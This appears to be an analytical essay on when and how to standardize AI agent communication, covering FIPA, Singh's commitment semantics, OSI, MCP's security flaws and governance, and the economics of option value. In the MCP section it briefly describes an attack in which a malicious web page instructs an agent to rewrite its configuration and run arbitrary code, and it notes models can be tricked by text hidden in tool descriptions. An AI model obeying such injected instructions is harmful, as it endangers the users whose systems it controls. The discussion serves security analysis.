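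FIPA built many of its other messages out of this one. An agent that sends "agree" is informing the receiver that it intends to do something. In the earlier example, the supplier's agent promised to hold a part for a garage until noon and sold it at eleven. Under FIPA's definition, this promise only reported an intention. If the agent intended to hold the part when it sent the message and later dropped that intention, it broke no rule. If it never intended to hold the part, it was insincere, and a footnote puts agents with reasons to be insincere outside the specification's scope.

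### Singh's objection

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, presented an early version of his objection at a FIPA meeting in April 1997 and published it in full in 1998. He mainly argued that a standard is useless if nobody can tell which agent broke it when an exchange goes wrong. FIPA's preconditions concern beliefs and intentions, which an outside party can't observe. Reading the agent's code wouldn't settle the matter, because most programs have no component labeled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists of beliefs can behave differently if the rest of their code differs. In practice, an agent would count as compliant if its designer declared that it was.

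Singh also thought the definitions were unsuitable for business. They require sincerity, which no company can assume in a negotiation, and they rule out some harmless messages. An agent that closes a deal by repeating "so the price is $5" violates the precondition for "inform" if it believes the buyer already knows the price.

He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, an approach he continued in Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. In the form that Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, describe, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and something the debtor must bring about if the condition holds. A merchant's offer, for example, commits the merchant to deliver the goods if the customer pays. Agents can create, fulfill or delegate commitments only by explicit communication.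 Here is the supplier's promise under both approaches:

| | FIPA's definition | Definition by commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the message | The supplier's agent intends to hold the part | The supplier owes it to the garage to hold the part until noon |
| What an outsider must check | The agent's intention when it sent the message | The message, and what happened to the part |
| Sale at eleven | No violation if the intention was real | Violation |

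An outsider can apply the second definition even if the supplier keeps its agent's code secret. This requires someone to keep the message, but A2A lets the agent doing the work discard it.

The nine contributors to Chopra and colleagues' paper, including Singh, agreed that FIPA's definitions don't suit open systems, though several had developed rival approaches and so weren't neutral judges. They disagreed about how much commitments solve. Frank Dignum argued that commitments only shift the problem to enforcement, because an agent may ignore its commitments unless an institution makes it comply. Amit Chopra replied that enforcement is a separate question, and that an institution has to be able to recognize a breach before it can punish one. Chopra seems right that recognition comes first, but most of the work of a cooperation standard would remain, including getting agents to comply.

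Chopra also described how messages can cross in transit, so a customer's agent may conclude that the merchant has made a commitment while the merchant's agent concludes that it hasn't. Even public commitments therefore need careful rules about when they begin.

By this time, Singh had given up on a single vocabulary for all agents. A price quote is a firm offer in a typical store, but on a stock market it may only report the last trade. He wanted each community to define its own messages, using a shared procedure for adding and refining them.

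### How far FIPA spread

FIPA had some success. By 2003, about 80 projects had reported using its specifications, and a test network called Agentcities connected nearly 150 agent systems. Three separately built toolkits exchanged messages in trials in 1999 and 2001 after only minor changes to the specifications. But the standard stayed mostly in research. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) finds that uptake was limited to academic and defense uses, and *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places both FIPA's language and KQML largely in research prototypes. FIPA became part of the IEEE Computer Society in 2005 and is no longer active, though its standards remain open to all.

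Many of those who adopted FIPA's message format ignored the formal meanings it defined. Pautret (2006), in *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, acknowledges that JADE, the main toolkit for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take these meanings into account. Pautret worked for France Télécom, which was still building software to supply them nearly a decade after FIPA's founding. The work was laborious. For example, if a programmer told a basic agent that the temperature was 10, and then that it was 11, the agent might still answer 10 when asked, until the programmer wrote a rule for updating that belief.

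The trials showed that programs could exchange FIPA messages, but they didn't test the standard's rule that senders must believe what they send. So a committee can insist on working implementations and still approve a rule that none of them follows.

FIPA also had a chance to change course. According to Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis in Chopra and colleagues' paper, FIPA asked in about 2001 for alternatives that relied on publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Some leading members responded enthusiastically, but FIPA kept the old model and made the specification a full standard in December 2002. By then Singh had been making his objection for more than five years. FIPA already knew of the problem but still found it easier to finish what it had started, so ignorance can't fully explain the mistake.

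Today's protocols reuse little of FIPA's language. A2A messages carry text, files or data without a label such as "inform" or "agree". A2A's task states "rejected", "canceled" and "failed" resemble FIPA's "refuse", "cancel" and "failure", but any system for delegating work would need something similar. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that MCP and A2A were designed in direct response to FIPA's complexity and its brittle shared vocabularies. If so, FIPA influenced them mainly by showing their designers what to avoid.

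Some researchers want to bring parts of it back. Botti complains that developers are ignoring decades of work on communication, negotiation and trust between agents. *CBCL* would let agents extend a shared language while a program checks each extension against safety constraints. *G2CP* (2026) has agents refer to the same entries in a shared knowledge graph instead of describing them in prose.

### Was the mental model to blame?

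The history of JADE suggests that defining messages by private states doesn't fully explain FIPA's failure. Developers could drop those definitions and keep the message format, and many did, yet FIPA's agents still didn't spread across the open web. Defining messages by commitments didn't catch on commercially either. Chopra and colleagues describe their field's impact as muted and note that it still lacked basic software tools.

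Du and colleagues emphasize that FIPA offered no way to find and identify agents across the whole internet, and no way to govern them. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* puts more weight on FIPA's complexity and wordy message formats. Petrova and colleagues think the main obstacle was that the agents couldn't reason well enough to do anything valuable, so companies had little reason to adopt a complicated standard for connecting them.

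Petrova and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence best because it also accounts for the failure of the commitment approach. It makes FIPA a stronger case against standardizing early, though for a different reason than Singh's. Better definitions would have made FIPA's standard easier to enforce, but there would still have been few agents worth connecting. That lack of agents is no longer a reason to wait, since companies already use agents on a large scale, but the problem of private states remains.

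### OSI and TCP/IP

Engineers often cite another failure as proof that standards shouldn't come first. In the 1980s, the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols competed with TCP/IP, which the internet still uses, to connect the world's computers. International standards bodies developed OSI with the backing of the European Community, national telephone administrations, and major vendors including IBM. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to method. OSI's committees set out to write complete formal specifications before implementations existed, while the internet's engineers required each proposal to come with a working implementation. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. OSI then effectively disappeared as a working suite.

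*The Real Options Approach to Standardization* (Gaynor and Bradner, 2001) argues that everyone could foresee that people would want email, but not which features or design they would prefer. Vendors and governments expected OSI's X.400 system to win, but after several generations of competing services, users chose the internet's simpler system.

OSI's failure is weaker evidence against early standards than it seems, because OSI had two other handicaps. First, its specifications were so complex that compatible products were difficult to build. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this complexity to the need to reconcile competing interests within ISO, and a later start would not have removed those interests. Second, TCP/IP was already in use. ARPANET, the US military research network that preceded the internet, had switched to it on January 1, 1983, and universities had built on it since. A simpler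 OSI, based on years of testing, might still have lost to TCP/IP.

The OSI committees wrote their standards before anyone had tried the design, but they were also trying to displace a rival with a growing installed base. They knew too little and arrived too late, so OSI's failure supports both sides of the dilemma.

TCP/IP further complicates the lesson because it was a fairly early standard that succeeded. Its designers published the specifications in 1981, a decade before the World Wide Web, but they were fixing a failure they had already seen. ARPANET had run since 1969, and its original protocol was built for a single uniform network and couldn't cope when engineers tried to add radio and satellite links. FIPA's designers also had an earlier failure to learn from, but they concluded from KQML that agents needed stricter definitions, and they were strict about the wrong thing.

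One OSI standard, X.509, did last. It defines the format of the certificates that websites still use to prove their identity. It may have survived because it had no established internet rival to displace.

### Clark's two elephants

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist and one of the internet's main architects, had a rule of thumb for when to standardize. He thought a new technology attracts a wave of research, which peaks and subsides, and then a wave of heavy investment by companies. The time to write a standard is in the gap between the two, and if the gap is too narrow, the effort fails. Before the research has subsided, the drafters don't understand their subject well enough. Once companies have invested, they are committed to different approaches and ignore the standard.

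FIPA fits the first half of this account. Petrova and colleagues found that the share of computer science publications mentioning FIPA's language or agent communication languages in general peaked in 2003, at about 44 in every 100,000, so FIPA finalized its definitions while research was still near its height. Clark's rule also assumes that companies invest in roughly what researchers studied, but the investment came some twenty years later and went into a different kind of agent. A committee that waited until 2010 would have been working in the gap between research and investment, and still would have written nothing useful about language models.

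With today's agents, there seems to be no gap between the peak of research and the start of rapid adoption. Publications on "agentic AI" rose from about 273 in every 100,000 in 2025 to 807 in the first five months of 2026. Part of that rise is fashion, because people now apply the term to work that would once have had another name, as Botti complains. Even so, research does not appear to have peaked, and adoption is already rapid. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took around two decades to reach a comparable number of connected computers.

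Gaynor and Bradner had noticed a similar problem in computing generally. In slower industries, standards come in the stable period after the market has chosen a technology. When a technology changes quickly, that period may be short or missing, and a useful standard has to appear within months.

Clark's rule may still help with narrower topics. Companies have invested heavily in connecting agents to tools, but their investment in rules for how agents bargain and what happens when one breaks an agreement is much less visible. If research on those questions settles before many businesses depend on the answers, there could be a gap in which to write standards. But drafters can't count on recognizing it in time, because they can tell that a lull in research was the gap only once the investment has arrived.

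### What could go wrong this time

A standard for today's agents could again be based on a mistaken idea of how they work. FIPA's designers assumed that agents would reason from explicit beliefs and intentions, and that they would understand one another only if people first defined a shared vocabulary. Neither assumption fits language models well. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) considers it relatively clear that they don't have beliefs or desires in the human sense, though developers still find those concepts useful for structuring agents. The models can also interpret ordinary language, so much of the work of defining formal vocabularies is no longer necessary.

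But natural language brings back some of the ambiguity that the formal languages were meant to remove. According to *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), current protocols such as A2A and MCP standardize the envelope of a message, as FIPA did, but do not manage its meaning. A committee that responded by writing detailed vocabularies for current models could repeat FIPA's mistake if later models learned to clear up misunderstandings themselves.

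Unverifiable rules are easier to foresee, but they remain tempting. A requirement that agents "bargain in good faith" has the defect Singh identified, because an outsider would have to know what the agent intended to check compliance. A rule that a quoted price stays valid for ten minutes is easy to check but narrow. An agent could honor every quote and still mislead its partner about the quality of the goods. Drafters may have to accept that some dishonest conduct will comply with the standard.

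Economists have shown in formal models that an early standard can also stop people from trying alternatives. FIPA doesn't illustrate this well, because so few companies depended on its standard that researchers could keep developing commitments for decades. The danger is greater when an early standard succeeds, because developers then build for it and nobody learns how a rival would have worked. A survey of failed standards therefore probably understates the harm of moving early.

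Some agents will look for ways to profit from cooperation rules, a further risk that message formats mostly don't carry. FIPA left insincere agents out of its scope. Jones and Artikis argued that an adequate language must also handle strategic and deceitful communication, which is to be expected wherever companies compete.

A standard might give each compliant agent a badge and require it to cooperate with other badge holders. Under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, agents earn 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one defects against a cooperator. If a share q of the badge holders are cheats who always defect, an honest agent earns 3 − 3q on average and a cheat earns 4 − 3q, which is one point more at any value of q. Once cheats make up more than two-thirds of badge holders, an honest agent earns less than 1 and would do better to give up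 the badge and defect. The rule therefore works in a trial where every participant is honest but fails as cheats join.

Rules that work as intended can also help the wrong people cooperate. One of Singh's sample rules for a seller's agent required it to quote the same price to every buyer within a set period. He meant it as a form of sincerity, and buyers might welcome it as fair, but it could also help sellers fix prices. Sellers who have agreed to fix prices have trouble trusting one another because each can gain by secretly offering a discount. Under the same-price rule, a seller who cuts the price for one customer has to cut it for all, and its rivals can find out by asking for a quote.

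## How early practice becomes hard to change

FIPA's standard was easy to abandon because few companies had built anything on it. Each company that builds on a practice makes it a little harder to change, whether a committee wrote the rule or developers copied one another. MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, has gone through much of this process in two years. Its maintainers have struggled to remove some early design mistakes, but they have pushed through one very large change.

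### From first adopters to lock-in

The people who start a practice often don't think of themselves as setting a standard. David (2000) gives several examples in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. The Remington engineers who finished the first commercially successful typewriter with the QWERTY layout never imagined touch-typing manuals. The companies behind the rival Betamax and VHS video cassettes didn't foresee how much film rental would matter. Each choice made sense for the business at hand, but other people then built larger systems on it.

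Paul David, an economic historian, calls such processes path dependent, meaning that where they end up depends on their history. A path-dependent process has several possible outcomes, and early events help determine which one it reaches. A room with a thermostat, by contrast, reaches the same temperature however warm or cold it was at the start.

Some invented figures show how the pressure builds. Suppose each user of a protocol gains 1 point for every 100 others they can reach. A rival protocol appears that is worth 20 points more to each user, but rebuilding a user's software for it takes away 10 points. A user who switches alone gains 20 points, loses 10 to the rebuilding, and can no longer reach anyone on the old protocol.

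| Users of the old protocol | Cost of rebuilding | Gain from switching alone | Gain per user if all switch together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | +5 | +10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| 3,000 | 10 | −20 | +10 |
| 3,000, after years of further building | 25 | −35 | −5 |

The better protocol can win over developers one at a time while the existing protocol has 500 users. Once the existing protocol has 3,000, the network effect keeps anyone from switching first, although everyone would gain from switching together. An agreement among the users could overcome this.

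By the last row, companies have trained staff on the old protocol, attached monitoring software to it and written it into contracts. The switching cost has risen to 25 points, so existing users would now be worse off even if they all moved together. Newcomers, who have nothing to rebuild, would still prefer the rival. Old practice may therefore persist because users can't coordinate or because the switching cost exceeds the benefit, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

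Economists have argued over this for decades. Stanley Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, David's best-known critics, called the story of QWERTY's inferiority a fable. David replied that path dependence doesn't imply inefficiency, and that inefficiency has to be shown case by case.

Change also becomes harder once an organization controls the specification, since it may have its own reasons to keep the protocol as it is. Bucknall and colleagues point out that whoever defines a widely used protocol has significant power over everyone who builds on it, even without formal authority.

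### David's blind giants

In a 1987 chapter, *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age*, David argued that a small subsidy or a large government order can decide the winner early in a contest between standards. Later, the leader's network effect outweighs anything a government is likely to spend. But governments know least about the alternatives at the start, when their policy has the most influence. David called public agencies in this position "blind giants".

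Collingridge had described much the same dilemma for technology in general. David adds a mechanism, which suggests that the opportunity can close quickly. In the example above, a sponsor would have to offer one developer nothing to switch at 1,000 users, 20 points at 3,000 and 90 points at 10,000. If the number of users doubles every few months, a committee that meets twice a year could miss the period when its support would have mattered.

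In the 2000 essay, David suggests that governments try to keep the market from settling on one option until people know more about the likely consequences. Governments could also fund research to inform the eventual choice, but he rejects the idea that they should pick winners.

David warned in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that delaying technical standards can slow the use of technologies that have to work together, and does not stop de facto standards from emerging, which may later turn out to be poor. If a committee postpones its rules on bargaining between agents, developers will settle the question in their own products. To keep the question open, somebody would also have to support rival approaches, for example by funding trials of several or by having large customers accept more than one.

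David was writing about governments, but companies run today's agent protocols. Companies face the same shortage of early knowledge, and a company whose design is ahead also stands to profit from ending the contest quickly.

### What MCP's maintainers could and couldn't fix

Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers, or roughly 150 new ones a day over the protocol's first 15 months. The number in use may be much smaller, and servers that nobody uses can be abandoned without disrupting anyone. The ecosystem also includes more than 170,000 separate tools.

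One early mistake was in how an agent's software, the client, gains access to a restricted server. In March 2025, the specification added an optional authorization system based on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register with an unfamiliar server without a human arranging it in advance. The system left much of the security work to server developers, many of whom lacked the expertise. When researchers tested real servers that used authorization, 96.6 percent had a flaw in how they handled this registration. Some flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access.

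The maintainers moved to a better method in November 2025, only eight months after introducing the first. But they kept the old one in use as a fallback so that existing software would continue to work, and they were still adjusting the old method's rules in the next revision. Such fallbacks are also a security risk, because an attacker may be able to exploit the old method for as long as systems accept it.

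Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer and exchange text with the client application through a channel called stdio. The client starts these servers with a command it reads from its configuration file. In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed a second problem: MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can influence the configuration may therefore be able to run any code they like, and every server built with the official kits inherits the weakness.

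One proposed fix would have required clients to start only verified servers, each with a manifest that describes the server and how to launch it. This would have broken the way every existing stdio server starts. Server authors would have needed to publish manifests, and client developers would have needed to enforce them.

Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol's trust model treats the configuration as trustworthy, so whoever develops the application that runs the client is responsible for protecting it. This argument has some merit, since an intruder who can rewrite files on a person's computer can often do harm without MCP. It is weaker where an agent can edit the configuration itself, because a malicious web page might contain instructions that lead the agent to do so. The episode shows how difficult a correction had become after 17 months, but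 it doesn't show that this difficulty decided the matter, since the reason Anthropic gave was about responsibility.

Bucknall and colleagues use both cases to argue more broadly that security is hard to add to a protocol after people have adopted it. One practical obstacle is upgrading without interrupting service or cutting off older systems. There are also economic obstacles, since adopters may wait for one another to move first, and users who have paid nothing for an insecure protocol may be unwilling to pay for a safer one. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, became a standard in 2000, yet half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default in 2017.

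They found the conditions under which a security deficit could build up in MCP, but they don't claim to have measured one. Some of the weaknesses are also in the models, which attackers can trick with text hidden in a tool's description, and no change to the protocol would fully fix that.

The economic part of the argument also applies to cooperation standards. Suppose a developer wants agents to keep signed records of their promises, which A2A doesn't require. Its agents can sign their own promises at once, but they gain little until their partners sign too. If they refuse to deal with agents that don't sign, they will have few partners at first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest ways to speed up the adoption of secure versions of MCP that might also help here: free automated checks, software kits that warn about unverified partners by default, and large customers or government agencies that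 require certification.

### Eight companies and two maintainers

Anthropic's donation of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation didn't spread control very widely. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the charters and membership rules and found that two lead maintainers have ultimate authority over the protocol and hold their positions for life. Below them, six core maintainers make the final technical decisions. Anyone may contribute, but only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the project's governance, and contributors have no procedure for removing them.

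The foundation's top membership tier is limited to eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board and one member of the technical committee. Members of the next tier together elect one board member, and other members have no seat on either body. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the founding projects, can each veto changes to the charter or an increase in the number of top-tier members. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026, so the leading protocol for tools and a leading protocol for agents are now under one board.

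Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which looks after most internet protocols. A committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints the task force's leaders, most for two-year terms, and participants can start a process to remove a leader early. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that the task force is less open than it looks. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of its contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of its draft documents.

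MCP is open source, so dissatisfied developers may copy it and develop their own version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, since many companies that might back a competitor already support MCP through the foundation. They worry that the people in charge could favor their employers' products or reject a feature that would help a competitor, and that the wider community could do little about it. They don't accuse anyone of having abused the arrangement.

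Concentrated control can make an entrenched design either harder or easier to change. A small group with an interest in the current design can keep it in place longer than users would like. The same group can also order a change that thousands of independent developers would never have agreed on, as happened in 2026.

### The July 2026 revision

In May 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released a near-final version of a revision that the project's blog described as the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The finished specification followed on July 28, twenty months after MCP first appeared, and removed two features from the protocol's core.

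Under the previous version, a client connecting to a remote server first had to perform a handshake, in which the two sides exchanged their protocol versions and capabilities. The server then typically issued a session number, which the client attached to every later request. This was a problem for popular services, which spread traffic across many copies of a server. Only a copy with the session's data could answer, so operators had to send each client back to the same copy or let all the copies share session data.

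In the new version, each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it, including the protocol version. A client can call a tool with one message, and any copy of the server can answer. If an application has to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the server gives the agent an identifier to include in later requests.

Much existing software no longer fit the revised standard. Servers that relied on sessions needed another way to keep track of users. Developers who had built on an experimental feature for long-running tasks, then only eight months old, had to move to a redesigned version that lacked the command for listing all tasks. Remote requests needed new labels in their headers, and servers had to reject any request whose labels didn't match its contents. The error code for a missing resource also changed, so a client that looked for the old code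 would miss the error. David used the term "angry orphans" for users left stranded by a change of standard.

The break counts against a strong form of the claim that MCP was becoming entrenched, namely that tens of thousands of servers made fundamental change impossible. The maintainers judged the break necessary and made it when the installed base was already large. They also said they didn't want such breaks to become normal, and adopted a policy of giving notice before removing features.

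After a new version is published, developers still have to move to it, and a client and server that both use the old version can go on talking to each other. The Model Context Protocol post came out ten weeks before the final specification, so it has no adoption results, only the maintainers' expectation that the most important official software kits would support the revision within those ten weeks. Updating a kit helps because one update can reach the many servers built with it, just as one flaw did in the case of stdio. But each server's owner still has to install the update and fix whatever it breaks. The best measure of entrenchment would be the share of traffic still using the old version about a year after the revision, which isn't available yet.

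Operators of busy services have their own reason to adopt the version without sessions, since it is cheaper and simpler to run. Requiring manifests for stdio servers would have given each server author extra work, mostly for the benefit of users. One success and one rejected proposal are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the economic argument that a protocol's users accept a painful change more readily when it benefits them directly. Rules about keeping promises seem closer to the manifest requirement than to the removal of sessions, since much of the benefit goes to the agent on the other side.

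### When agents can translate

The history of typewriters and video cassettes may be a poor guide to how hard it will be to change agents' practices, because a language model can read a newly published specification and write the software to comply with it.

Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that this ability undermines lock-in across the digital economy. To connect two services, programmers have traditionally had to match the data fields, write code for both sides and repair it whenever either service changed. Agents can do most of this work themselves. If a company refuses to offer a machine-readable connection, an agent can use its website as a person would. As connecting services becomes easier, customers can leave a service or use several at once, and a dominant company gains less by being incompatible.

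Agora, a protocol that Marro and several colleagues built in 2024, lets two agents start out in ordinary language. If they often exchange the same kind of message, they agree on a written description of a format for it, and a model writes code to handle that format. Other agents can use the same description, and no committee has to choose the formats in advance. Interpreting free text is expensive, so the agents do it only for unusual requests.

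In the earlier example with 3,000 users, a good translator would reduce the points lost to rebuilding, perhaps from 10 to 1. It would also remove the 30-point loss, because a developer who switched could still reach everyone on the old protocol. A developer who switched alone would then gain 19 points instead of losing 20. Marro and Torr therefore recommend that developers equip agents with adapters that translate between MCP, A2A and later protocols.

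How much translation helps depends on its accuracy. A translator that handles each field of a message correctly 99 percent of the time will get every field right in only 82 percent of messages with 20 fields. Marro and Torr warn that agents may invent a match between fields or leave out an important one, which can corrupt data without anyone noticing. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, and developers can test translation code once and then reuse it, so accuracy will probably become less of a problem over time.

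It is harder for an adapter to connect two protocols when the new one needs information that the old one doesn't carry. If the new protocol requires a signature on every offer and the old one has no place for signatures, an adapter can't supply one that the sender never made. It could sign on the sender's behalf, but the signature would then prove only what the adapter claimed. Security improvements and records of commitments add information in this way, so both sides still have to upgrade.

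Customers' dependence could also shift from the old protocol to the agents that translate for them. Marro and Torr acknowledge that if most connections run through a few companies' agents, those companies gain bargaining power over the services they connect, and may steer users toward businesses that pay them. Partly for this reason, they want developers to set up light conventions now, while the ecosystem is young. They still prefer to start early even though they expect translation to make mistakes easier to correct.

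### Bargaining habits are a different case

The evidence so far concerns message formats, which have a written specification, a version number and maintainers who can revise them. Agents' bargaining habits may have none of these. If sellers' agents settled on the one-minute limit for unanswered offers imagined earlier, nobody could issue a revised version for them all to adopt.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) shows how such habits can arise. Its experiments repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 copies of a language model. Both agents in a pair picked a name from the same list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. The agents could remember only their own recent encounters and weren't told that they belonged to a larger group, yet one name came to dominate the whole group.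 Some names became dominant more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference, so a developer couldn't have predicted the convention by testing one agent.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. If there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group abandoned its convention and adopted the other name. The number required varied widely, depending on the model and on how strongly its agents favored the existing name.

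A simple model helps to explain why a minority can be enough. Suppose everyone in a large population follows an old rule except for a committed share c, which always follows a new one. In each round, every other agent deals with three random partners and then adopts whichever rule most of them used. If a share x currently follows the new rule, the chance that at least two of three partners do so is 3x² − 2x³. The share following the new rule in the next round is therefore

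c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³).

Suppose each agent looks at three partners. If 10 percent of agents are committed to the new rule, it spreads to about 17 percent of the population and stops. If 12 percent are committed, it eventually takes over completely. The threshold is exactly one-ninth, or about 11 percent. It rises to about 17 percent when agents look at five partners. If every agent could observe the whole population, the committed group would have to be a majority. Conventions among agents with short memories are therefore fragile, because an agent will sometimes meet several dissenters in a row and misjudge what is normal.

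Committed agents earn less than others at first. In the earlier contest between CliqueBot and FairBot, agents earn 3 when their rules match and 1 when they don't. With those payoffs, a committed agent in a 12 percent minority initially earns 1.24 on average, while everyone else earns 2.76. An individual business would have little reason to accept that loss. A company whose model runs a fifth of all the agents in a market might accept it for a while, especially if the new rule favored its customers. It could also change the behavior of all those agents in a single update, possibly by accident. A standards committee has no agents of its own and would need such companies to cooperate.

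This suggests that bargaining habits could be easy for a large developer to overturn and hard for anyone else. The naming experiments may also make change look easier than it would be in business, because the agents had no stake in which name won as long as they agreed. In business, sellers whose prices move quickly may prefer offers that lapse after a minute, while buyers who want to compare may prefer offers that stand until noon. Whoever benefits from the current habit has a reason to defend it, even if both sides would rather have either rule than none.

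Translation doesn't help much here either. An adapter can convert the wording of an offer from one format to another without loss. But suppose a seller's agent treats its offer as having lapsed at 9:01, and a buyer's agent, which treats the offer as open until noon, accepts it at 11:00. The wording was translated correctly, but the agents still differ on whether there is a contract. Someone has to decide which rule applies, and the agents would have needed that decision before they started.

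Researchers have counted MCP servers, but nobody has counted agents' bargaining habits, so it is hard to say how entrenched those habits already are. They would also be easy to miss. An agent that treats silence as a refusal may never say so, and its own developer may not know, whereas every request under the new version of MCP includes the version it uses.

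## When waiting has option value

As practice becomes entrenched, a standards committee has to judge whether what it could still learn is worth the delay. Economists developed a method for making this kind of judgment about land use in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and the planner learns the future benefits only at the start of the second period. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the real case of a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

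### A road through a forest

Suppose a road through a forest would bring 2 points of benefit in its first year. After that, it is equally likely to bring 10 more points or, if the forest turns out to be valuable, to do 8 points of net damage. The later years are therefore worth 1 point on average, and building now has an expected value of 3. A planner who considers only these averages would build.

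Now suppose a survey will establish the forest's value within a year. A planner who waits loses the first year's 2 points but then builds only if the news is good, for an expected value of 5.

The option value is 4 points, the difference between choosing after the survey (5) and choosing blind after the same delay (1). The delay itself loses 2 points, so the planner gains only 2 by waiting. Economists have used "option value" for both figures. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if one waits, here 4, from the net value of waiting, here 2. A committee can therefore be right to act now even when the value of learning is positive, if the delay would lose more than the learning would gain.

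OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. Removing any one from the example makes waiting the worse choice.

| Situation | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 3 | 5 |
| No survey is coming | 3 | 1 |
| The planner already knows the road will do well | 12 | 10 |
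| The planner can remove a bad road for 2 points | 6 | 5 |

Even if a bad road can be removed, waiting remains better in this example as long as removing it loses more than 4 points. Fisher (1997) stresses in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something in the meantime.

Evidence on the size of option value in practice is thin and mixed. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that option value justified some extra conservation of Costa Rican forests but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that the chance to learn more before committing accounted for over 75 percent of what they would pay on average.

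In the road example, the forest is still there after a year, but agents' practices may change while a committee waits to set a cooperation standard. Suppose the same figures describe a rule on breach, and practice might harden so much during the year that the committee can no longer introduce the rule. Waiting then yields 5 points only if the committee can still act. Once the chance of losing that ability exceeds 40 percent, waiting is worth less than the 3 points from adopting the rule now. The OECD chapter describes a similar complication in climate policy, where money spent on control may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay cannot be undone either.

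### Two users and two technologies

Unlike the road planner, who decides alone, people adopting a standard also care what others adopt. If they try different rules to find out which is better, they lose the benefit of sharing one. Choi's *Standardization and Experimentation* (a 1994 working paper, published in a journal in 1996) models this tradeoff.

Choi imagines two users choosing between two incompatible technologies, whose merits they can learn only through use. They can standardize early by agreeing on one at the start, or each can try a different one and see whether they converge later. Choi's real example of early standardization is the ISDN standards for digital telephone networks, which industry participants planned together from the outset. The example of waiting is local area networks, which began as incompatible products from different vendors and moved toward standards as people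 learned the products' merits.

The special case that Choi solves completely uses six quantities:

- vH and vL are the high and low values a technology can turn out to have for each user. They are equally likely.
- D is the network benefit, which each user gets in any period when both use the same technology.
- s is the cost to one user of switching technologies in the second period.
- r is the correlation between the two technologies' values. At r = 1 they always turn out equally good or equally bad, and at r = 0 the value of one reveals nothing about the other.
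- d is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

If the users agree on a technology at the start, each expects its average value, m = (vH + vL)/2, plus D in each period. If they try different ones, each expects only m in the first period, which is D less.

In the second period both users know both values. If the technologies turn out equally good, each user keeps its own and the network benefit is lost again. If one is better, its user keeps it and the other user switches. They then receive vH + D and vH + D − s respectively, an average of vH + D − s/2. The table compares each outcome with the m + D each user would expect under an early standard.

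| Result of the trial | Probability | Average payoff in the second period | Difference from an early standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values | (1 + r)/2 | m | −D |
| One is better | (1 − r)/2 | vH + D − s/2 | (vH − vL − s)/2 |

Multiplying each difference by its probability, weighting the result by d and subtracting the first-period loss gives each user's gain from trying first:

−D + d[(1 − r)/4 × (vH − vL − s) − (1 + r)/2 × D]

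The derivation assumes that users behave in the second period as just described, which requires three conditions:

- D ≤ s. Otherwise a user might switch for the network benefit alone, even if the technologies were equally good.
- vH − vL > s − D. Otherwise the user of the worse technology wouldn't find it worthwhile to switch.
- (1 − r)/2 × (vH − vL) ≤ s. Otherwise users who had agreed early on a technology that proved bad would move together to the untried one.

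Choi also assumes that one period of use fully reveals a technology's value, that this value then stays the same, and that the users start with identical preferences and can't pay each other to switch.

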